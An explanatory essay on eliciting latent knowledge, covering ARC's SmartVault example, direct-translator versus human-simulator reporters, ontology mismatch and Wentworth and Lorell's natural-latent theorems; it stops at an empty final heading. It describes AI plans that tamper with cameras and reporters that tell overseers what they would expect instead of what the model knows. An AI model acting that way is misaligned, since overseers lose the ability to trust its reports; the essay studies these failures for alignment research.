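# Translating between an AI model's concepts and human concepts when the two may not be shared

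## What is the translation problem, and what would shared concepts contribute?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot observe. Part of this problem is translating the model's concepts into human ones. A model develops its own set of variables for representing the world, called its ontology, and ordinary training does nothing to make those variables match human concepts such as "diamond" or "theft". Reading facts from the model's internal state therefore requires first working out which parts of it represent what. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide variety of minds in the same environment converge on roughly the same concepts. If this is true, a translator can look for the model's versions of human concepts.

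This form of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. When ARC announced its first technical report in December 2021, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers had been raising similar questions for about ten years, and the report gave them a concrete case to argue over.

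### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a single diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system does it. The AI system uses a predictor, a trained model that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches over many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

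A person can follow some action sequences, but many are far too complicated. A complicated sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that displays a picture of a diamond. The predicted video looks fine either way, so the search rates a theft behind a screen as highly as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them because a capable enough system may find plans that get around any given set of sensors. The owner would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

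The information the owner needs does seem to exist, though. To forecast correctly what a covered camera will show, the predictor must account for the covering somewhere in its computation, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge, though they have no formal definition of it. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact, and that tracking should be part of the reason the model predicts well. If a model meets those conditions for "there is a screen over the camera" and still outputs that the camera shows the real room, they count it as giving a wrong answer despite knowing better.

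A reporter is a component trained to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. In the SmartVault, it is a second output head attached to the same network, and the owner could ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", the owner has enough information to reject the plan, even if they will never understand how the theft would have worked.

The reporter is hard to train because training needs questions with known answers, and people can supply answers only for situations they understand. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any attempt at tampering is clumsy and visible, and have people label what happened. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over and nobody can tell from the footage what is happening.

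### Two reporters that agree in training

To see how this recipe might fail, Christiano and colleagues assume something specific about how the predictor works inside: it reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node comes with a rule that gives the probability of its values once the values of its "parents" (the nodes with arrows into it) are fixed. Multiplying the rules together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs that the net can describe:

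P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the nodes one has observed and computing how probable the values of all the others then become.

The predictor takes the first part of the video and the action sequence as given, and computes probabilities for everything else in its Bayes net, including the second part of the video. The person who labels the training data has a Bayes net with different nodes. They see both parts of the video and the action sequence, infer what probably happened, and answer questions using the relevant nodes.

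One possible reporter, the direct translator, maps the predictor's beliefs into human concepts and reports them. For each node in the human net, it applies a function to some of the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is still easy, because the direct translator can search those points for the diamond and check which of the human values its location falls under.

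Another possible reporter, the human simulator, gives the answer a human would give after seeing the same observations. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part from the predictor, and runs the human's inference on them. It does not use anything else the predictor has computed about screens or robbers.

The human simulator and the direct translator can give opposite answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the person cannot follow the action sequence, is initially 90% confident that the diamond will stay where it is, and gives an independent 1% chance to a screen that shows a fake one. The footage shows a diamond if either of these is true, which has probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. After seeing a diamond in the footage, the person should believe it is really there with probability 0.9 / 0.901, or about 99.9%. The human simulator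 does this calculation and answers "yes". The predictor, which has worked out what the actions do, might put the chance that the diamond is still there at 2%. The direct translator uses that figure and answers "no".

This never happens in the training data, where the weak AI's actions are easy to follow and the person works out correctly what took place. The answer a person would give is therefore also the answer that the predictor's state supports, so the two reporters produce the same output on every correctly labelled case. They have the same loss, the measure of error that training minimises, so training on these cases does not favour either one. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, since it reproduces a person's mistakes and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they think there are plausible ways to make them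 very rare and that the problem is hard enough without them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still explains ELK by contrasting the same two reporters. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation simulator", because whatever checks the answers need not be a person. They also give a more everyday example than the diamond. A model learns to judge whether code is correct from snippets that an engineer has labelled accurately. It may have learned to predict correctness, or to predict what the engineer would say. We could tell which only by testing it on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

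Christiano and colleagues accept that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net, and expect any real predictor to be a mess of heuristics and special cases. They doubt that this messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train. They want a training method that works however the predictor works, so they reject any method that fails on a simple predictor that could exist. This worst-case standard is stricter than asking what today's models will probably do, and much of the disagreement over how far natural abstraction can help depends on whether one accepts it.

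### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK. In this case, the AI simply does inference in its own probabilistic model of the world, this model matches the human one somehow, and the main difficulty is to find out how. For the SmartVault, this means finding the functions that the direct translator applies. In an appendix, they describe the purpose more broadly as mapping between the two models so that goals people state in their own terms can be translated into the AI's terms.

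They credit the idea to earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and regard it as essentially equivalent to what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the pointers problem. Wentworth's version is about latent variables, or latents, which a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. The owner of the vault observes pixels, and the diamond's location is a latent that explains them. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in someone else's model of it, correspond to such latents.

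Solving ontology identification would not solve all of ELK, because a predictor might also contain learning processes or goal-directed search of its own, which raise separate difficulties. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Their "narrow" version of ELK covers only questions with clear right answers, so it does not require a perfect translation. It includes the case where a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one. It excludes the case where someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, so a reporter may be unsure what to call that without counting as a failure.

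Even for the plain cases, Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why one should expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both forecast well because each corresponds somehow to reality, so it ought to be possible to go from one net to reality and from reality to the other. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how long or complicated the combined route would be.

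### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect a simple translation between an AI's concepts and human ones (Wentworth, 2021, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*). It holds that most physical systems have a compact summary containing everything relevant to things far away from them, that these summaries are people's everyday concepts, and that a wide variety of other minds will learn approximately the same ones. For example, an apple's shape, colour and position make a difference across the room, but the individual motions of its molecules make almost none. A mind that has to predict or act on things at a distance will therefore tend to keep track of the shape, colour and position, whatever the mind is made of.

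In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth notes that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. If a picture takes n bits to store, there are 2ⁿ possible pictures and 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways of dividing them into apples and everything else. Finding the right division by brute force would take about 2ⁿ labelled pictures, with n in the millions. Since a baby needs only one or two, it must have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before hearing the word. Wentworth thinks the baby already has the concept, or something very close to it, because the world makes it an obvious one to form.

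This evidence may not apply to machines, because babies share a brain design and an evolutionary history with the adults who teach them. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023) warn that similarity between human minds is only weak evidence about all minds. The original post presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim that still needed testing. Since then, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have defined a kind of variable, the natural latent, for which they can prove that translation between two models is possible.

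If true, the hypothesis would make translation simpler for the owner of the vault. Without it, the function from the predictor's nodes to "the diamond is in the room" might be enormously complicated. Christiano and colleagues note that as the predictor's net grows, direct translation can become more complex than the entire human model, with no obvious upper limit, while simulating a human gets no harder. If the predictor already has a variable close to the human concept, translation becomes something like looking up an entry. A person inspecting the network would have less to find. A short translation would also help training schemes that penalise complicated or slow reporters in the hope of ending up with the direct translator.

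*What Does The Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK?* (Wentworth, 2022) describes ELK as one of the framework's main intended applications and sketches how it might work for the diamond. If the real diamond has a tiny flaw, anyone who sees the flaw in one frame expects it in every other frame that shows the same stone, so the flaw is part of the information that connects those frames. If a screen is then put up that displays a copy without the flaw, the earlier frames no longer help the predictor predict that detail in the later ones. That break in the predictor's expectations is a sign that what looks like one diamond is really two different things, a stone and a picture, though a perfect copy would cause no such break.

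### Four separate questions

Even if a model shares our concepts, its answers may not reflect the information it has. For them to do so, several other conditions must hold, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

**Does the model contain a counterpart of the human concept?** A shared target, meaning a variable in the model's ontology that corresponds to a given human concept, would settle this, but it isn't strictly necessary. The predictor that tracks every point in space has no variable for the diamond's location, yet a simple function of its variables gives the location exactly. Even if the hypothesis holds in general, a particular fact could still be missing from the model. Wentworth observes that an efficient predictor might never compute what happens behind the screen, since it only has to predict the picture on the front. By the standards of Christiano and colleagues,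 such a predictor does not know where the diamond is, so leaving out the location would not be a fault in the reporter. Wentworth hopes that one could still simulate the scene using what the predictor has learned about how objects move. The predictor also has to represent the screen, so a question about the camera might work even if a question about the diamond doesn't.

**The counterpart may be hard to recognise.** A network may contain the right variable among a great many others. In 2022 Wentworth's method produced one summary that mixed the wall, the lighting and the diamond together, and separating them was an unsolved problem. Some wrong candidates will also closely resemble the right one. Christiano and colleagues mention the risk of finding a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond" instead of one for the diamond. The activations of these two neurons change together on ordinary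 footage, and both correspond to human concepts, so convergence between minds does not by itself distinguish them.

In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth answers the general worry by saying that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. No two lie arbitrarily close together, so pointing near enough to one picks it out. A commenter in the same discussion distinguishes a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, under which our concepts are one of many good ways to divide up the world, from a stronger "unique" one. Humans and the AI are bound to end up with the same concepts only if the stronger hypothesis is true. The example of the baby and the apple lends some support to uniqueness among humans, but the success of compact scientific theories, which Wentworth also cites, supports only usefulness.

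**Does training select a reporter that uses shared concepts?** The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns what is inside the predictor, but the reporter that training produces depends on the labels, the loss and the learning algorithm. The human simulator matches the labels whether or not the predictor has a neat variable for diamonds. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same set of variables, which removes ontology mismatch, and still prove that a broad class of training methods can produce the simulator. Shared concepts are therefore not sufficient for honest reports, at least for methods that evaluate only a model's answers.

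**What happens to concepts without a counterpart?** Lang, Chan and Jenner split the hypothesis into smaller claims. One of the weaker ones is only that most minds learn subsets of the same stock of concepts, and these subsets can overlap a great deal or hardly at all. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but could learn it from a few examples, and a further claim is that general-purpose minds can learn all the natural abstractions in this way. They caution that a larger mind may keep track of more detail than a human brain can handle.

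A concept that only the model has may be harmless for narrow questions. If a thief exploits some effect in the camera's transistors that no physicist has described, the owner can still understand that the diamond is gone. A human concept with no counterpart in the model is more of a problem. In listing the limits of their framework, Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's model of the world. The direct translator has no function to apply to such a variable, but the human simulator can still answer because it uses only the video, the actions and the human's Bayes net.

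## In what ways can a model's concepts fail to match ours?

### Ontological crises

The earliest work on ontology mismatch was about a single agent that outgrows its own concepts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, as described by classical physics. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them. The agent then has to work out what its goal means in the new terms before it can plan. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

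As a remedy, De Blanc proposed a function φ that maps states of the new ontology to states of the old one. The agent's utility function U assigns each old state a number for how desirable it is, so the agent can value a new state s by computing U(φ(s)). The direct translator has the same form as φ, mapping states of the predictor's ontology to states of the human's.

To choose φ, which maps new states to old ones, de Blanc pairs it with a second function that maps old states to new ones. Translating a new state into old terms, predicting an action's effect with the old model, and translating the result back should give nearly the same probabilities as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction. Matching states should also produce matching sensor readings.

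In de Blanc's example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. Its model of the corridor has four cells, and the agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The best mapping φ from ten runs of a search program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

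This criterion would fail in the SmartVault. Christiano and colleagues note that if someone tampers with the sensors so that a robbed vault looks like a safe one, the best-scoring function maps the robbed vault to the safe one, because that reproduces exactly what a human would expect to see.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, considers an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. This goal looks easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers might not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or they might know and still have no idea how to find the atoms in the agent's model of the world.

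Suppose they avoid the second difficulty by letting the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms. When the agent sees evidence of quantum physics, the simplest explanation available is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains the computer. A sensible agent would instead reinterpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons", but Arbital presents finding a general rule for this as an open problem.

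Even under that reinterpretation, the original goal doesn't settle whether to count carbon-14, which has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we think of a mind as made of parts, chimpanzees have some of the parts and lack others, and our old concept of a person doesn't settle the question.

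These problems can arise before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would represent things at several levels, using wing shapes for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised its fundamental physics.

### When the model works at a lower level

The predictor with a node for every point in space is an example of a model that works at a lower level than its owner. Let n be one complete setting of its nodes, and let D(n) be the set of points where n places diamond. The translating function f is then:

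- f(n) = "inside the SmartVault" if D(n) lies within the vault's walls
- f(n) = "inside a robber's pack" if D(n) lies within a pack that a robber is carrying
- f(n) = "out of the country" if D(n) lies beyond the border

The predictor is usually uncertain about n, so the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the settings that lead to the same answer:

P(location = v) = sum of P(n | first part of video, actions) over all n with f(n) = v

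The vault and the border don't move, so f can store their coordinates. But a robber's pack does move, so f must locate it among the points before checking whether the diamond is inside. Translating "diamond" therefore also requires rules for recognising packs and robbers.

Christiano and colleagues give a more exact version using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and how many of its neighbours are alive. The predictor assigns probabilities to whole histories of the grid. The humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and infer objects from these counts, such as a "D" that has five cells and moves diagonally. The direct translator answers "Is there a D at this place at time t?" by looking up the cell pattern for D and adding the probabilities of all the histories in which that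 pattern is there at that time. This works well for D, but the humans also have a category, "Active", for things that grow and shrink unpredictably. No single pattern corresponds to it, so the translator would need a broader rule.

Understanding a question does not make its answer any easier to find. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives the example of a person in a room with a computer that runs a molecular simulation. Even if the person fully understands that we want to know what actually happened, they still have to work it out from the molecules.

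Christiano and colleagues find deep physical mismatches useful to think about but don't expect them. They think that if one did occur, the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out, and scientists would be unusually well placed to trace how the new structures make up the old ones.

### When the model works at a higher level

A model's concepts might also leave out things that people care about. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions using alien principles of sociology that don't refer to what any individual wants or believes. Such an AI might predict how a slogan will spread through a town, and so correctly predict that nearly everyone will tell interviewers they like the new mayor. But its owner might want to know whether people actually like the mayor, which those principles don't describe.

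In the diamond example, many settings of the predictor's nodes correspond to one human answer, so a function from settings to answers exists. In the town example, one setting of the predictor's variables may fit several human answers. The residents may like the mayor, or they may be repeating the slogan to avoid trouble. If the predictor's variables are the same in both cases, no function of them can distinguish the two, so a translator could at best give each a probability.

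Christiano and colleagues think one could still translate the alien principles into predictions about individuals, since the AI should be good at forecasting what each person will say. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which would answer from the forecast interviews alone.

### Messy mismatches

Christiano and colleagues worry most about models with internal variables that a person might not recognise as concepts at all and that are neither more detailed nor more general than ours. For example, such a model might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or it might reason directly from a vast web of correlations that captures real regularities but has no levels.

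In the vault, for example, a predictor of this kind might combine thousands of cues, such as reflections, the time since the door last opened and the pattern of recent actuator commands. Each cue would improve the forecast slightly, but none would represent the diamond. Some weighted sum of them might track the diamond's presence on ordinary days, but it would be hard to say whether that sum was the model's belief about the diamond or something the analyst had constructed.

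Arbital describes a much stranger case, in which a program predicts a camera's output by simulating a whole universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To find out how much diamond there is in our world, we would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, look for a concept like "diamond" and hope that the civilisation had already worked out the amount. Such a program could predict very accurately, so accurate prediction alone does not guarantee that a model has concepts we can read.

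In 2021, Christiano and colleagues offered evidence for alien concepts from the language models of the time. Researchers recognised some structures in these models, but there was a great deal they could not interpret. This evidence is weak, because a familiar concept in an unfamiliar format would look just as opaque. Christiano and colleagues themselves consider it plausible that such models mostly use human concepts.

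### Concepts that only one side has

A model may lack a concept that humans use. Christiano and colleagues give the example of miasma, the "bad air" that people once blamed for disease. Suppose an AI's model of flu contains viruses, while its overseers believe in miasma. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers can explain such a cluster only by miasma. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces these clusters and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. But if a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should answer no, even though the overseers would see the same ten sick people and still conclude that miasma was present.

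When the direct translator has no matching variable, this lets it look for whatever normally plays the human concept's role in explaining events. A human simulator would say "miasma" in both cases. But Christiano and colleagues don't insist on this answer and would not reject a training method for getting it wrong. They leave it to philosophy to clarify the overseers' idea of miasma, which is too vague to settle many questions.

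The same approach works better for ordinary objects. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields may have no variable for a chair that lasts from one minute to the next. It should still say yes when someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. For the person asking, "it's the same chair" explains why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05. That explanation would be wrong if someone had swapped the chair for a carefully chosen copy, even by a method that no human understands.

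A model can also have a concept that people lack. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines inside Bob's brain that work on principles unknown to us. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and the machines make him say "7". Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an explanation, since Alice never had a more detailed one. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". If the machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers such things, it would be plainly false to say he answered from memory. Such a concept therefore matters to narrow ELK when it makes a human explanation false.

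A model might also keep the label for a human concept but use it for something else. Christiano and colleagues mention a model that keeps its "diamond" node while the node's meaning changes. They consider this as bad as losing the node, and worse if nobody notices.

### Which concepts are most likely to differ?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, interpreted this as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis almost completely, and gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right. Yudkowsky described a more graded view in a comment on the post.

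Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because concepts used purely to predict the natural world are likely to overlap with ours. The overlap should be smaller for concepts about actions and what one can do with things, which depend partly on one's body and tools, and smallest for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Easiness is not in the environment, and an AI that never experiences effort may have no such category. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Another participant in the thread lists "appealing" as reflective too, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective.

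Yudkowsky puts human values among the heavily reflective concepts, along with corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. If that is right, we could find an AI's concept of an electron and still know little about whether it has a concept of human wellbeing. The diamond in the vault is an easier case. A former institute employee, commenting on the same post, recalls that Yudkowsky was once fairly optimistic about ontology identification because he thought carbon atoms in diamond were a stable concept.

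Several replies dispute the reflective end of the scale. One commenter points out that human values help to explain what people do, so an efficient model of anything closely tied to human behaviour should represent them fairly explicitly. Another notes that we could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand without finding the same things easy ourselves. Wentworth partly agrees in a reply about a year and a half later: "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that predicts humans, but an AI would use it very differently than we do. Wentworth also suspects that corrigibility is not reflective after all. Yudkowsky explains it through what an error-prone AI would want from a second AI it was building, but it may be possible to describe the resulting behaviour directly.

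These replies are stronger for eliciting knowledge than for giving an AI good values, because a reporter needs the model to represent what people find easy or good, but not to share their point of view. However, the replies apply only to models that predict people in some detail, and Yudkowsky himself allows in his comment that "easy to understand" might have a counterpart.

One commenter compares humans to thermostats. We can say that a thermostat "wants" its sensor to be at the right temperature, or that it "wants" the whole room to be, and nothing in the device determines which description is correct. People might look just as ambiguous to a much more capable AI, so finding "the human ontology" would be partly a matter of interpretation. This seems a more serious problem for values than for diamonds, since people can at least agree on what clearly counts as a diamond.

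Another participant expects the mismatch to grow with the model's accuracy, whatever the concept. On this view, our ontology has some prediction error built in, so any model with much less error must use a very different ontology. Such an AI could still understand people very well by modelling their flawed concepts. It would then contain a counterpart of "diamond", but within its model of what humans believe, which a human simulator would also use.

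## When is translation between two ontologies mathematically guaranteed?

Two models can make exactly the same predictions using completely different internal variables, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. The owner of the vault and the predictor could therefore agree about every frame of footage and still share no concepts. Wentworth and Lorell find a condition on one agent's latent that guarantees it is a function of the other agent's latent, whatever that latent is, and they prove that no weaker condition gives the same guarantee.

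### Two agents with the same predictions

Call the agents Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two photographs of a room or two separate chunks of a gas. Alice and Bob give every combination of values the same probability:

P(x₁, x₂ | Alice's model) = P(x₁, x₂ | Bob's model)

Alice and Bob can disagree about the rest of the world. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable A, and Bob with a latent variable B.

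Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means accounting for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. For Alice's latent, the formula is:

P(x₁, x₂ | A) = P(x₁ | A) × P(x₂ | A)

Once we know A, seeing X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls in this way. If we don't know the bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but if we do, the earlier rolls are irrelevant.

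The extra condition is redundancy, which means that either observable is enough by itself to work out the latent. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, a bike's colour is redundant across small patches of a picture of the bike, because any one patch shows the colour. A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk reveals nothing more about a distant chunk.

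In an invented example, two cameras photograph a gemstone from the left and the right. Each photograph shows whether the stone is clear or yellow, and whether the lamp on that side is on. The colour and the two lamp states are independent, and each has two equally likely values. Alice's latent is the colour, which is a natural latent. Bob's latent is the colour together with the state of the left lamp. It also mediates between the photographs, but it isn't redundant, because the right-hand photograph doesn't show the left lamp. We can get Alice's latent from Bob's by ignoring the lamp, but not the other way round.

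### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The main theorem is called "mediator determines redund", where a redund is any variable that satisfies redundancy. If M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is a redund over them, then R is a function of M. Intuitively, M is the only route by which X₁ and X₂ can share information. Both contain R, so R must also be in M.

The exact case has a short proof. When M is fixed at a value m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Suppose R has value r with probability p, given m. By independence, the probability that both functions output r is p × p. But both functions always output R, so this probability is also p. Therefore p² = p, so p is 0 or 1, and R has only one possible value once M is fixed.

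Real variables rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average number of bits we still need to specify Y when we know X. It is zero if X settles Y, and one bit if X leaves us with a coin toss. Let ε_red be the larger of H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), and let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once we know M. Then:

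H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Small errors in the conditions therefore lead to a small error in the conclusion. Each imperfect reading of R adds at most ε_red to that error, and any dependence between X₁ and X₂ that does not go through M adds at most ε_med.

### The guarantee in both directions

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund, and since Bob's latent is a mediator, A = g(B) for some function g. This result depends on Alice and Bob making the same predictions, because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must always match in both of their models.

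For the converse, suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's no matter which mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is fixed. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements are exactly the redundancy condition, so only a natural latent gives Alice the guarantee.

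If Bob uses X₁ as a latent, he has memorised a photograph instead of forming a concept. Allowing for this possibility suits the worst-case standard of Christiano and colleagues, but it also limits what the converse proves. If Alice's latent isn't natural, some possible Bob lacks it, but the actual Bob may still have it. In the gemstone case, Alice's latent might consist of the colour and the left lamp. It would translate easily if Bob had the same latent, but not if he had memorised the right-hand photograph.

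If the vault's owner is Alice and the predictor is Bob, only the owner's concept has to be natural. The predictor's variables can be arbitrarily strange, provided that together they explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Under these conditions, even a predictor that works from thousands of unrecognisable cues would contain enough information to determine the value of the owner's concept.

A natural latent is both the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redund, since it determines every other redund. So if Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* applies this to two batches of 1,000 rolls of one die. To reasonable precision, the die's bias is both the smallest summary of everything in one batch that helps predict the other and the most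 we can work out from either batch alone.

### When a natural latent exists

Some pairs of observables, X₁ and X₂, have no natural latent. An exact one exists if and only if some quantity can be computed from either observable alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity.

We can picture this as a table, with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. In the gemstone case, each photograph has four possible values, so the table has sixteen cells. Eight of them have probability 1/8 each, and the others are impossible because the two photographs never show different colours. If we group the rows and columns by colour, the possible cells form two square blocks, one for clear and one for yellow, and the natural latent is the label of the block.

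This structure disappears with a little noise. Suppose each camera instead gives a single reading of the stone's colour, and each reading has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. All four combinations of readings are now possible, so only a constant always comes out the same from both cameras. A constant can't explain why the readings usually agree, so no exact natural latent exists, even though the stone's colour is the obvious explanation. The best approximations are also poor, since one reading leaves about 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the other.

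If each camera takes 1,000 readings, though, both majority verdicts will almost always be right, and the colour becomes very nearly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate like this. Their error bound grows with the number of observables, so for 1,000 rolls of a die they recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 rather than treating each roll as a separate observable.

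### A worked example with coins

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, the mediator M is the coin's bias, and R is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often.

The flips are independent once we know the bias, so ε_med = 0. We can compute the first batch's median exactly from that batch but only estimate it from the second, so the redundancy error is our remaining uncertainty about that median after seeing the second batch.

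Let N₂ be the number of heads in the second batch. Under Carol's assumptions, each value of N₂ from 0 to 1,000 has probability 1/1001. For each value, let q be the probability that heads were in the majority in the first batch. The remaining uncertainty is:

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If the second batch had 700 heads, q is almost 1, so there is practically no uncertainty. If it had 500, q is one half, so the uncertainty is one bit. The average uncertainty over all values of N₂ is about 0.058 bits.

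A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and each contributes up to one bit, so the average is roughly 0.06 bits.

The theorem then gives H(R | M) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore has, on average, very little uncertainty about which side won the first batch. The factor of two allows for errors in reading R from both batches. Here R can be read from the first batch without error, so a more careful calculation lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

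Because these figures are averages, they can hide rare failures. Suppose someone tampers with the vault's camera in one case out of a thousand, and the predictor's variables leave a full bit of uncertainty about the diamond in those cases and none in the others. The average uncertainty is then only 0.001 bits. A translation could look almost perfect by this measure and still be worthless whenever someone tampers with the camera.

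### Latents that the evidence does not settle

Redundancy is a demanding condition because either observable alone must determine the latent's value. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives an example that doesn't meet it. Depending on the temperature, your mirror may fog up and you may have goose pimples. Even if you could learn as much about the temperature from either sign as from both, you still wouldn't know it exactly. The temperature here is a "stochastic" latent, whereas the natural latents in the theorems above are "deterministic".

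Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists too, and the 2025 post contained what they believed was a proof. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report finding a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours of work. Lorell then proved the conjecture in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026), using language models to help write the proof and Lean, a computer proof checker, to verify it.

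Lorell proved that for any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1771 times as large. People in the comments have since brought this constant below 7 and shown that it must be greater than 2. If the stochastic latent's errors add up to 0.01 bits, the original bound on the deterministic latent's error is almost 18 bits, which is no guarantee for most concepts. With a constant of 7, the bound is 0.07 bits.

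The deterministic latent may be cruder than the original concept. Wentworth or Lorell replied to the commenter that, in the mirror example, the latent would probably only separate temperatures at which the mirror fogs from those at which it doesn't. The theorem would guarantee a translation of that distinction, but not of the temperature itself.

### Objections to the formalism

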